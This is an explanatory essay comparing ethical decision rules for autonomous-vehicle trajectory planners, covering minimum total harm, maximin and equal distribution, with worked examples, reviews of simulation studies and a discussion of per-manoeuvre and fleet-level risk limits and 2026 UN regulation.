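Once each person near the car has an expected harm and a weight, the planner has a list of numbers for every manoeuvre. It then uses a decision rule to compare the lists and choose a manoeuvre. Most of the rules in published planners come from older debates about how to share out money, donor organs and other scarce goods. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that a sum of money usually stays the same however people divide it, but total risk changes from one manoeuvre to the next. A planner therefore has to consider both how much risk there is and who bears it.

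An invented case shows how the rules differ. A pedestrian walks out against a red light in front of a car with one passenger. The car can brake in its lane, swerve left towards an oncoming driver, or swerve right into a cycle lane with a cyclist in it. Harm to each person has a weight of 1.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
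| Brake | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Swerve left | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Swerve right | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

### The smallest total

The simplest rule is to add up everyone's expected harm and choose the manoeuvre with the lowest sum:

choose the manoeuvre a that minimises Σ wᵢ·hᵢ(a)

Here hᵢ(a) is person i's expected harm if the car performs manoeuvre a, and wᵢ is that person's weight. Evans and colleagues derive the rule from John Stuart Mill's principle that actions are right in so far as they promote happiness, but adapt it so that the car minimises pain. Geisslinger and colleagues call it the Bayes principle and divide the sum by the number of people. In the example, the car swerves right, with a total of 0.37.

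A strong argument for choosing the smallest total is that it minimizes the expected number of serious injuries when harm is the probability of a serious injury and all the weights are 1. If the estimates are right, more people would be seriously injured in a city full of cars that followed any other rule.

The objection is that the total does not depend on who bears the harm. The cyclist in the example has done nothing and would be safe if the car braked. Instead, the car exposes her to an expected harm of 0.30 to spare the pedestrian 0.35. Evans and colleagues say that such a decision can look almost like targeting one road user to save the others. Geisslinger's thesis gives a starker case. One option gives the first person a 50% chance of the worst possible injury, a harm of 1, and leaves the second person safe. The other gives each of them a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The expected totals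 are 0.50 and 0.60, so under the rule the first person bears all the risk, although many people would rather share it.

Small changes in the inputs can also reverse the result for the cyclist. Braking has the lower total if the planner has underestimated her harm by a sixth, or if it assigns a responsibility factor above about 0.14 to the pedestrian, who crossed on red.

### The smallest worst harm

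The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities are fair only if they benefit the people who are worst off. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. Since any of them might end up at the bottom, he thought they would make the bottom as good as possible. Philosophers call this maximin, because it maximises the minimum. For a planner it becomes:

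choose the manoeuvre a that minimises the largest wᵢ·hᵢ(a)

In the example, the car swerves left, because nobody then has an expected harm above 0.25, even though swerving left also has the highest total. The choice does not depend on how many people have the highest expected harm. If the oncoming vehicle were a bus with 20 people on board, each with an expected harm of 0.25, the total for swerving left would be 5.30, and the car would still swerve left.

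Evans and colleagues do not use the rule in this bare form. They add three limits:

- The car must keep obeying traffic law. People rely on that law to settle conflicting claims in normal traffic, and someone hurt by a car that had abandoned it could fairly complain, perhaps in court.
- The car may not endanger people who had no part in the interaction that led to the dilemma.
- The car may minimise the largest expected harm only while everyone else's stays below a danger threshold.

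Suppose the danger threshold is 0.20. Swerving left is no longer allowed, because the passenger and the oncoming driver both have an expected harm of 0.25, so whichever of them counts as the worst off, the other is over the threshold. The same limit also resolves the bus case. Of the two remaining manoeuvres, swerving right has the lower maximum expected harm, but it endangers the cyclist, who had no part in the pedestrian's decision to cross. The ban on endangering uninvolved people therefore excludes it. The car brakes, and the pedestrian bears an expected harm of 0.40, the highest figure in the table. The duty to obey traffic law leads to the same result if crossing the centre line and entering the cycle lane are both illegal.

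In a case like this, the limits alone determine what the car does, so the maximin formula has no effect. The formula matters only when the car still has two or more lawful manoeuvres that endanger nobody but the people already involved. For example, the car may have to choose how hard to brake when there is a pedestrian in front and a motorcyclist behind who has been following too closely.

Geisslinger and colleagues use a different version of maximin, which leaves out probability. Their planner looks for the greatest harm that anyone could suffer in a collision, however unlikely that collision is, and tries to make it as small as possible. Applying this version to the example requires splitting the expected harms into their two factors. Suppose that:

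- if the car brakes, it is certain to hit the pedestrian, with a harm of 0.40;
- if it swerves left, there is a 50% chance of a head-on crash with a harm of 0.50 for both the passenger and the driver;
- if it swerves right, there is a 50% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.60;
- if it swerves either way, there is also a 10% chance of clipping the pedestrian, with a harm of 0.50.

These figures match the table, but the worst possible harms are now 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, so the car brakes. Two rules meant to protect the worst off therefore endanger different people.

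A rule that ignores probability is hard to defend on its own. It would count a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.61 as worse than a guaranteed harm of 0.60. The thesis acknowledges the problem with a milder case, in which the rule selects guaranteed harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over a 50% chance of the worst injury to each.

### Equal distribution

A planner can also try to keep people's risks close together. Geisslinger and colleagues measure inequality by averaging the differences in risk between every pair of people. With four people there are six pairs. If the car brakes, the differences are 0.38, 0.02, 0.02, 0.40, 0.40 and 0, which average 0.203.

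Evans and colleagues start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that an action can do more good simply by distributing it better. Their formula is

choose the manoeuvre a that minimises Σ wᵢ·varᵢ(a)·hᵢ(a)

where varᵢ(a) is a variance, a squared distance from an average. They do not specify which average. It could be the average over the four people in one manoeuvre, or one person's average over the three manoeuvres. The choice matters:

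| Measure of inequality | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between pairs | 0.203 | 0.158 | 0.155 | swerves right |
| Variance formula, average over people | 0.0350 | 0.0067 | 0.0131 | swerves left |
| Variance formula, average over manoeuvres | 0.0219 | 0.0135 | 0.0128 | swerves right |

Squaring gives one large deviation more weight than several small ones, so the cyclist's 0.30 counts heavily in the second row, where the other three figures are low. If a regulator required only that manufacturers distribute risk equally, they could choose which of these measures to use, and therefore whether to favour the cyclist or the oncoming driver.

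Comparing each person's total risk is also misleading. A car estimates its own risk from collisions with everyone around it, but each other person's risk only from a collision with the car. Its own total is therefore too high relative to theirs, and a planner that tried to equalise the totals would shift risk away from its passengers. The thesis avoids this by comparing the risks from each possible collision separately. In the example, that method still favours swerving right.

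No one proposes equality as the only rule. In an example from the thesis, equality alone would mean giving two people the worst possible injury for certain rather than giving one of them a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1, because only the first option treats them the same. Equality is useful as a correction to other rules, because pedestrians and cyclists usually have the highest risk near a car and narrowing the gaps in risk tends to protect them.

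### Adding the principles together

Since each rule gives absurd results somewhere, Geisslinger and colleagues combine them. Their planner gives every trajectory a risk cost:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B ÷ n)·J_R

The terms are:

- J_B, the average risk, which is the total divided by the number of people, n.
- J_E, the average gap between pairs.
- J_M, the greatest possible harm, raised to a power γ of 1 or more.
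- J_R, the sum of each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility factor.

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much each principle counts. The preprint repeats the average-risk term where the responsibility term should be. In that formula, taken literally, the two average-risk terms would cancel out and the planner would ignore total risk. The version above comes from the thesis, which also divides the responsibility term by n.

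The thesis describes the power γ as an empirical factor that brings the worst-harm term into the same range as the others. Possible harms are much larger than risks because they are not multiplied by a probability, and raising a harm below 1 to the power γ shrinks it. The choice of γ has a large effect. The table gives the total cost in the example with all three weights set to 1 and no responsibility term.

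| | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.708 | 0.796 | 0.848 |
| γ = 5 | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.325 |
| γ = 6 | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.294 |

The car brakes and endangers the pedestrian when γ is 5, but swerves right and endangers the cyclist when γ is 6. Reviewers of such a planner should therefore treat γ as a moral parameter, like the weights.

Dividing by the number of people causes another problem. Geisslinger and colleagues do it so that the balance between the principles does not depend on how many road users are present. But if there are also ten people on the pavement who are in no danger whatever the car does, the costs with γ at 6 become 0.094 for braking, 0.126 for swerving left and 0.124 for swerving right, so the car brakes instead of swerving right. The onlookers change the car's choice, and therefore who gets hurt, because they dilute the average risk and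 the average gap but not the worst-harm term. Counting only the people whose risk differs between the manoeuvres would solve this problem.

The thesis also considers choosing at random, which some people think is the fairest way to treat equal claims. Geisslinger rejects this because the car would sometimes carry out a trajectory that its own calculation had ranked lower, which would be difficult to justify afterwards. That is a good reason when one manoeuvre is clearly better, but a weak one when two are as close as 0.155 and 0.158. A planner that chose at random would have to choose once and keep to the result, since it recalculates ten times a second and might otherwise switch back and forth. The planner also works too quickly to ask people for their consent to each decision, so at most they could agree to the weights in advance.

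### Do the principles fit together?

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise this way of combining principles. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

Maximin is probably the clearest case of a principle used out of context. Rawls proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, not for single decisions made in a second. He also set probabilities aside because people behind the veil of ignorance have no basis for estimating them. That reason doesn't apply to a planner that has just calculated them.

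In the four-person case, the same planner's principles conflict, because its worst-harm term favours braking while its other two terms favour swerving right. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides of a similar dispute in medical ethics. Beauchamp and Childress say doctors should balance a short list of principles, such as doing good and respecting the patient's choices. Gert, Culver and Clouser object that such a list gives no guidance when the principles conflict, because no theory connects them. Assigning weights to the principles settles every conflict, but the principles themselves don't justify one set of weights over another.

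In his thesis, Geisslinger argues that the conflict between the principles is the reason to combine them, since each goes wrong in some case when used alone. He notes that the European Commission's expert group also asked for several shared principles, and that philosophers tend to look for a final and consistent theory, whereas engineers try to improve on what exists. This is a fair answer to the charge of conflict, because people often weigh competing considerations without a theory that ranks them. It does less to meet the charge about context, because including a principle in a sum does not restore a justification the principle has lost.

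Combining the principles does not always remove their absurd results either. Suppose one manoeuvre gives two people risks of 0.10 each, and another gives them 0.09 and 0, with crashes of equal severity. The second is better for both people. But if average risk and inequality have equal weights, the second scores 0.045 + 0.09 = 0.135 and the first scores 0.10. The planner picks the lower score, so it chooses the manoeuvre that is worse for both. With two people, this can happen whenever the weight on inequality is more than half the weight on average risk. A designer can prevent it by keeping that weight low, or by first discarding any manoeuvre that is worse for everyone than another available one.

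### Comparing the rules in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner against a selfish one and one that ignored risk, using 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. Some scenarios were recordings of real traffic and others were hand-designed dangerous situations. They covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. For the test, the researchers gave the principles equal weights and left out responsibility.

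The thesis repeats the comparison using weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst harm, which come from an online survey. It also tests each principle alone. The table shows the total harm in all the simulated crashes, with each harm measured on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Planner | The car itself | Everyone else | Of these, vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
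| Smallest total | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equal distribution | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Smallest possible worst harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Weighted sum | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The worst-harm rule produced almost as much total harm as the planner that ignored risk, and more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner. The rule is meant to protect the people in the worst position, but it left them worse off, most likely because it avoided severe but improbable crashes by risking more probable ones.

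Equal distribution protected vulnerable road users best. Compared with minimizing total harm, it reduced the harm to them by 0.69 but increased the harm to the car's own passengers by 5.42, nearly eight times as much.

Compared with the selfish planner, the weighted sum cut the harm to vulnerable road users by more than half and raised the harm to the car's passengers by 6%. The harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to everyone outside the car, also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23. The weighted sum therefore shifted harm from pedestrians and cyclists to people in vehicles, roughly as the expert group had asked.

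But the weighted sum's results barely differ from those of the smallest total. Vulnerable road users suffered slightly less harm under the weighted sum, 1.50 against 1.58, though overall harm was slightly higher. With so few crashes, neither difference means much. On this evidence, a designer could start with the smallest total, which is easier to explain and has no γ to set, and add a small term for equality if pedestrians still bear too much of the risk.

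The planners' results are so close partly because the rules agree in most traffic. The thesis found that the costs for average risk, for inequality and for the car's own risk rise and fall together, since a trajectory that keeps the car clear of a cyclist protects both. It also measured how far apart the trajectories favoured by different principles would be after two seconds. The choice of rule matters most in the scenarios where the average distance was more than 10 m.

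The simulation's figures are useful for comparing planners, but they do not predict injuries on real roads. The other road users followed fixed paths, so a vehicle behind might run into the autonomous car where a real driver would have braked. The autonomous car could also hit walls and road edges, which the others never did, and this inflates its share of the harm. The scenarios were harder than ordinary traffic, and the car followed its planned path perfectly.

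### Risk as other people see it

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* raises a different objection, that Geisslinger's planner assesses risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a car passes through another driver's blind spot and then pulls in ahead. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver did not know the car was there and could not have predicted what it would do. The paper is right about this uncertainty, but it is mistaken when it adds that the planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in velocity.

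The paper's own planner estimates two risks for each pair: the car's risk from the other vehicle, and the other vehicle's risk from the car, given how well its driver can predict the car's movements. It can then minimise one of three costs:

- egoistic: the average risk to the car;
- altruistic: the average risk to the others;
- collective: the mean of the two.

The collective cost is effectively the smallest-total rule, so in the four-person case it would make the car swerve right. An altruistic car would ignore the passenger's 0.25 and swerve left, because that leaves the other three people with a combined 0.30.

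The test used 683 CommonRoad scenarios, made up of 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recordings from an American motorway. Each scenario ran seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the collective and altruistic planners, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result, because it put the car at much greater risk without reliably making other road users much safer.

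Accounting for others slowed the collective planner only slightly. At the T-junctions it covered about 52 m on average, within about 1% of the egoistic planner's distance, while the altruistic planner covered as little as 46 m. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its behaviour well, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back when they could not.

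These percentages refer to estimated risk, not to crashes, and a planner that minimises a quantity will score well on it. As in the 2,000 scenarios, the other vehicles did not react to the car. The paper also set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how well other people can predict a car are still at an early stage. The scenes are junctions, merges and a motorway, so the study gives little evidence about pedestrians. It does support, with a different planner and a different measure of severity, the finding that a car can make others safer with a modest increase in risk to its own passengers.

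### Learning to follow a rule

The planner that Li and Okhrin trained by trial and error uses the same three terms for average risk, inequality and worst harm, but it limits their combined score instead of trading it off against other goals. During training, the planner maximises its reward for driving well, subject to keeping the accumulated score below a set value. The training procedure raises the penalty on the score when it exceeds that value and lowers the penalty when it is below. In principle, once the planner is comfortably within the limit, training does little to reduce the risk to others any further.

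Li and Okhrin trained the planner on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded and tested it on 75 others, with three limits. They also trained a selfish version that counted only the risk to the car. At every limit, the ethical version exposed other people to less risk on average: 0.071 against 0.099 at the strictest, 0.088 against 0.157 at the middle one and 0.099 against 0.119 at the loosest. At the two stricter limits, it was also safer for the car. Li and Okhrin conclude that driving considerately also protects the car's own passengers.

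That conclusion needs more evidence. The average risk to the car differed between the two versions by at most 0.013, while the standard deviations ranged from 0.011 to 0.023. At the loosest limit, the selfish version was safer for the car. The effect also depended on how well the training worked. With a simpler neural network, the ethical rule left other people with more risk than the selfish rule did, 0.213 against 0.158 at the strictest limit.

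In one test scene, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way street with dense oncoming traffic. The full planner stayed behind the cyclist, while the version with the simpler network tried to overtake through a narrow gap, even though it had the same cost limit.

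## Setting the level of acceptable risk

The rules for combining harms rank manoeuvres by how much risk they carry and who bears it, but they don't determine how much risk a trip is worth. A car that puts "safety first" would choose 40 km/h over 50 because it can stop sooner, then 30 over 40, and so on until it was stationary and useless. The principle also sets no upper limit on the room the car leaves beside a cyclist. Somebody therefore has to state how much extra risk is acceptable for a given amount of travel.

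A designer can state the acceptable level of risk as a limit on each manoeuvre, or as a penalty that the planner weighs against time and comfort. A regulator can set a requirement for the whole fleet, such as fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. These standards don't automatically agree, and a limit that looks strict for one manoeuvre can be far too loose for a fleet.

### A limit on each manoeuvre

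Geisslinger and colleagues use a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. They point out that authorities already set such limits implicitly, since an urban speed limit reflects a judgment about how much risk is acceptable to keep traffic flowing. In their example, a car that comes up behind cyclists stays there because overtaking would exceed the maximum acceptable risk and staying behind would not.

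In a simulation of a similar case, a car follows a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a risk limit, the planner overtakes because its cost function rewards returning to the target speed. With a limit of one in ten million for each planned trajectory, it stays behind the scooter, even though it has no explicit rule about scooters or safe gaps.

The planner in that simulation looks two seconds ahead. With only one second, it could not assess the overtaking properly and might start a manoeuvre it should have ruled out. Experts quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) noted that staying behind another vehicle may pose little risk at first, but that prolonged hesitation could make unsafe conditions more likely. For example, an impatient driver might try to pass both the car and the scooter.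 A limit on risk over the next two seconds would not account for that danger.

The designer also has to choose which measure of risk to limit. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares four common ones. Suppose that overtaking carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash with a harm of 0.4, and no other danger:

- The expected harm is 0.4 ÷ 2,000, or 0.0002.
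- The value at risk at 99.9% is the level that harm does not exceed in 99.9% of cases. Here it is 0.
- The conditional value at risk is the average harm in the worst 0.1% of cases. Half of those cases are crashes, so it is 0.2.
- The worst case is 0.4.

The car may overtake if a limit of 0.1 applies to expected harm or value at risk, but not if it applies to either of the other measures. According to the paper, no trajectory is best under every measure and every level of acceptable risk.

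Lowering the limit does not always make driving safer. In later simulations with Geisslinger's planner, the total harm across the 2,000 scenarios was 15.21 without a limit. It fell to 12.00 with a limit of one in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 with a limit of one in a million. One likely reason is that the simulated road users could not brake for a car that slowed down. The average speed was also slightly higher with the strictest limit than with the loosest, so these simulations can't show how much a strict limit would lengthen trips on real roads.

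### A price for risk

The planner can also weigh risk against comfort and mobility. In ordinary driving, the weights that Geisslinger's planner gives to each determine how much risk the vehicle will take to save a second.

Goodall cites prices of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's time. Suppose a car with one passenger passes 100 m of parked cars. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h takes an extra 1.8 seconds, which costs about two thirds of a cent. At these prices, slowing down is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by more than one in 1.4 billion.

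Now suppose that once in ten million passes, someone steps out 10 m ahead. At 40 km/h the car just stops in time. At 50 km/h it hits the person at 32 km/h, with a 0.6% chance of killing them. Slowing down therefore prevents one death in about 1.7 billion passes. That is not quite enough to justify slowing down, so a planner that counted only deaths would stay at 50 km/h. But the collision also has a 16% chance of causing serious injury, and a planner that counted each serious injury as even 1% as bad as a death would slow down.

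This method makes the rate of exchange between time and risk explicit, but it can give strange results. A delay counts twice as much with two passengers as with one, so the car has less reason to slow down for the same pedestrian. An empty robotaxi would have no reason to drive at 50 except to avoid delaying the people behind it. The method also sets no upper limit on the risk the car may take. In the scooter simulation, the planner accepted more risk to regain speed as the car fell further below its target.

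Combining a limit on risk with a penalty for it avoids some of these problems. The limit rules out dangerous manoeuvres however much time they would save, and the penalty gives the planner a reason to reduce risk below the limit. Geisslinger and colleagues combine the two in this way, but they want society to set the value of the limit. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the task of balancing safety against efficiency currently falls mainly to the designer.

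*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* proposes setting the limit by comparing risks and benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines. Its first attempt compares automated vehicles with other kinds of transport. A limit based on the safety of trains would be much stricter than one based on motorcycles.

### A requirement for the whole fleet

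A regulator can require a safety result and leave individual manoeuvres to the manufacturer. The best-known version is the positive risk balance, the requirement that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving. Germany's ethics commission made this a condition for licensing in 2017, and accepted the remaining, technically unavoidable risk as long as the condition is met.

The other common standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, which need not involve a comparison with human drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says that in American practice this depends on how useful the product is, how many people it endangers, how severe and how likely the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible. A car could therefore be safer than human drivers and still carry an unreasonable risk, because a cheap change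 would have removed it.

A fleet requirement measures what people care about, the number of injuries, but it doesn't specify how the planner should drive. A fleet could meet it even if some of its cars overtook recklessly, as long as they drove carefully enough the rest of the time. To connect the requirement to the planner's decisions, a designer has to convert risk per manoeuvre into risk per mile.

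### From manoeuvres to miles

Limiting each manoeuvre to a one in a million chance of serious injury could still leave a fleet far less safe than human drivers. A car in a city might perform five manoeuvres a mile, counting turns, lane changes and overtaking. If every manoeuvre carried the maximum risk, the fleet would cause five serious injuries per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or a death per million miles. To match it, the limit would have to be 0.21 ÷ 5 = 0.042 per million manoeuvres, or about 4 in 100 million.

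| Allowance per manoeuvre | Serious injuries per million miles if every manoeuvre uses it | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5 | 24 times as many |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 2.4 times as many |
| 4.2 in 100 million | 0.21 | the same |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05 | a quarter |

The two rates are not perfectly comparable, because one counts injured people and the other counts vehicles in crashes. The benchmark also includes crashes that somebody else caused. If the automated car's planner could not avoid half of those 0.21 crashes, only half the allowance, about 2 in 100 million, would be left for the car's own manoeuvres.

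But most manoeuvres should be much safer than the limit. If one manoeuvre in a hundred reached a limit of one in a million and the others carried almost no risk, the fleet would cause only 0.05 serious injuries per million miles. To derive a limit from a fleet requirement, a designer therefore needs to know how often the car comes close to the limit.

The unit of a risk limit also matters. The limit in the scooter simulation was one in ten million for each two-second plan. At 30 mph, a mile takes 120 seconds, or 60 consecutive plans. A car that stayed at the limit throughout would cause about six serious injuries per million miles, nearly 30 times the rate for human drivers.

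At limits this low, small errors in the planner's assumptions also cause large errors in its risk estimates. Suppose the planner uses a bell curve for another person's position and every collision causes a serious injury. For a collision probability of 4.2 in 100 million, the person's most likely position must be about 5.4 standard deviations from the car. If the true standard deviation is just 10% larger than the planner assumes, the real probability is about 13 times higher. Few planners are likely to have been checked that far out on the curve, so a manufacturer must count actual injuries, as well as add up its planner's estimates, to establish that it meets a fleet requirement.

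Rates per hour can mislead in the same way. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025), a preview of a vehicle safety conference, describes a talk that criticises targets such as one death per billion hours. That risk looks tiny to one driver but adds up across a fleet. If 100,000 cars each use a system for an hour a day over 15 years, they accumulate about 550 million hours, and a system that just meets the target has a 42% chance of killing at least one person. The talk proposes a stricter reference, effectively no incidents in the fleet, because the usual targets don't match the field record of mature safety-critical car systems. This in effect judges the software by the standard for parts such as brakes rather than the standard for human drivers.

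### Who loses when the average improves

A fleet can cause fewer injuries overall and still make the roads more dangerous for some people. Koopman and Widen quote an example from Goodall in which a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves a net 900 lives.

A shift in risk from passengers to cyclists can be too small to notice on any single trip. Suppose a planner drives slightly closer to cyclists to stay further from oncoming trucks. Per 100 million miles, this prevents three serious injuries to the car's passengers and causes one to a cyclist. In a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, six fewer passengers and two more cyclists are seriously injured each year, a net reduction of four. If the cars pass one cyclist per mile, the added risk is 1 in 100 million per pass, which is below even the strict limit of 4 in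 100 million.

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts with the person exposed to a risk, instead of the total risk to everyone. He argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is not absolute, because nobody could drive or light a stove if it were. Imposing a risk on someone can be acceptable if it is part of a fair social arrangement that benefits that person.

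By this standard, a cyclist can reasonably accept robotaxis that endanger her less than the drivers they replace, even if she never rides in one. She can object to the shift in lane position because it makes her worse off to benefit passengers, even though they gain three times what she loses. She might accept the shift as part of a larger change that leaves her safer than before, but she could still ask why the operator did not preserve her share of the improvement.

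A regulator could apply this idea by requiring a positive risk balance for each group separately. The European Commission's expert group similarly recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face a higher risk of harm than before. But smaller groups have fewer injuries, so it takes longer to show that they are safer. If cyclists suffer a tenth of the injuries, showing the same percentage improvement for them takes about ten times as many miles. A regulator could require strong evidence that overall risk has fallen and, for each group, only that there is no sign of an increase.

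### Why a risk balance is not enough

Koopman, a safety engineer, and Widen, a law professor, regard a positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient. One problem is that the comparison can credit the software with safety that comes from other features of the car. Suppose human drivers have 100 fatal crashes over some distance in ordinary cars, and would have 80 in newer cars with automatic emergency braking. Software driving the newer cars has 90. It has a positive risk balance against ordinary traffic, but it has made the newer cars more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of a partial automation feature in which early users crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature on than off, though they still crashed much less often than the average American vehicle.

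The type of road can distort the comparison in the same way. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A fleet that stayed on the safest roads could easily beat the state average even with mediocre software.

A good overall safety record does not excuse a bad act either. Koopman and Widen observe that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". When a driver runs a red light, courts judge that act, whatever the driver's record. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for software, with the manufacturer responsible. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes every remaining death by rolling through stop signs. Few people would tolerate that, since the company could prevent those deaths by having its cars obey the law. Tesla had to recall vehicles that failed to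 stop completely at stop signs.

Koopman and Widen are equally critical of safety records that leave out crashes where someone else was at fault. If robotaxis brake so unexpectedly that people run into them twice as often as into human-driven cars, traffic has become more dangerous, even if every driver behind is legally to blame. Koopman and Widen want a fleet to do better than human drivers both in the crashes it causes and in all the crashes it is involved in.

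These requirements are sound, but they leave the designer with a conflict. A rule that forbids every foreseeable kind of bad driving may sometimes increase total harm, for instance by never letting a car cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. Koopman and Widen want manufacturers to lobby to change such a law instead of ignoring it. That is a reasonable division of labour, but cyclists would have less room until the law changed.

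### How much safer people want the cars to be

Many people want automated vehicles to be far safer than human drivers. In a study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Koopman and Widen, people would tolerate a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broad acceptance required one about a hundred times as safe. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that matching human drivers will not be enough for widespread acceptance, citing work by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) on the psychology behind "extreme safety demands".

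A hundredfold improvement over the human benchmark would mean about one crash with a serious injury or death per 480 million miles. Waymo has had three such crashes in 271 million miles, a rate about one-nineteenth of the human benchmark. Better software alone may not be able to achieve a hundredfold improvement, because people will keep hitting the cars.

Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people hold autonomous vehicles to a higher standard than human drivers. Nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. Slotkin describes the power cut in San Francisco shortly before Christmas 2025, when Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked intersections. Nobody was hurt, but the stalled cars made the news, unlike the deaths of the roughly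 115 Americans killed in crashes with human drivers on an average day.

Overconfidence probably explains part of the demand, but people also have better reasons for it. If a sober, attentive driver crashes half as often as average, switching to a vehicle that is 10% safer than average raises her risk by 80%. One event can also affect many automated cars at once, as the power cut did. That event was harmless, but a faulty software update might not be, and the average over a quiet year would not reflect that risk. Unlike people who choose to drive, pedestrians near a robotaxi also bear a risk for someone else's benefit.

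These reasons support a standard above the human average, especially for people outside the car, but they don't establish that the car should be a hundred times safer. A passenger who wants a hundredfold improvement can decline to ride until it arrives. If the law imposed that standard on everyone, people would keep dying in crashes that a much safer car would have avoided, even if it fell short of the standard.

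### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves make this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report on the cost of waiting for nearly perfect automated vehicles. Koopman and Widen credit the report with popularising the idea that a vehicle only 10% better than human drivers should be on the road.

In a simplified example, a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars would replace a tenth of all driving. Human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year in that share. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 400 of them, and cars that are 90% safer would prevent 3,600. If the safer cars are ten years away, keeping the 10% safer cars off the road until then would result in 4,000 deaths that they could have prevented.

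The result depends on how the early cars affect the later ones. If driving on public roads helps engineers reach the 90% improvement one year sooner, that saves another 3,200 lives. But if the early cars cause a scandal, and the public keeps all automated cars off the road for two years just as the better ones are ready, the delay leads to 7,200 deaths, more than the early start prevented. Koopman and Widen fear something like this, and warn that overemphasising total deaths will make the public lose trust in the industry. Neither side can show in advance which effect will be larger.

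They also question whether anyone would know that a car was 10% safer. To distinguish a 10% reduction in deaths from luck, a fleet must drive far enough that human drivers would have caused about 240 deaths, which is around 22 billion miles at the American death rate. A company deciding whether to launch has to use milder crashes and simulations to predict deaths, and it has a financial interest in an optimistic prediction. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after the company's test cars had driven far fewer miles than human drivers average per death.

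If early autonomous cars turn out to be more dangerous than human drivers, present road users bear a risk so that future ones can be safer. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial, and on Hansson's view it is hard to justify to a pedestrian who gains nothing from it. The case for launching early is therefore strongest when the evidence already shows a clear improvement over human drivers, as it does for Waymo, and weak for a newcomer that has published no mileage.

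### What the law requires

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The January draft said "competent and careful" driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026), which is a higher standard than the average driver.

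The draft rules set no limit on injuries per mile. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they rely instead on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. This lets the standard rise as technology improves, but each authority has to judge how much risk is unreasonable, so authorities may disagree about the same car.

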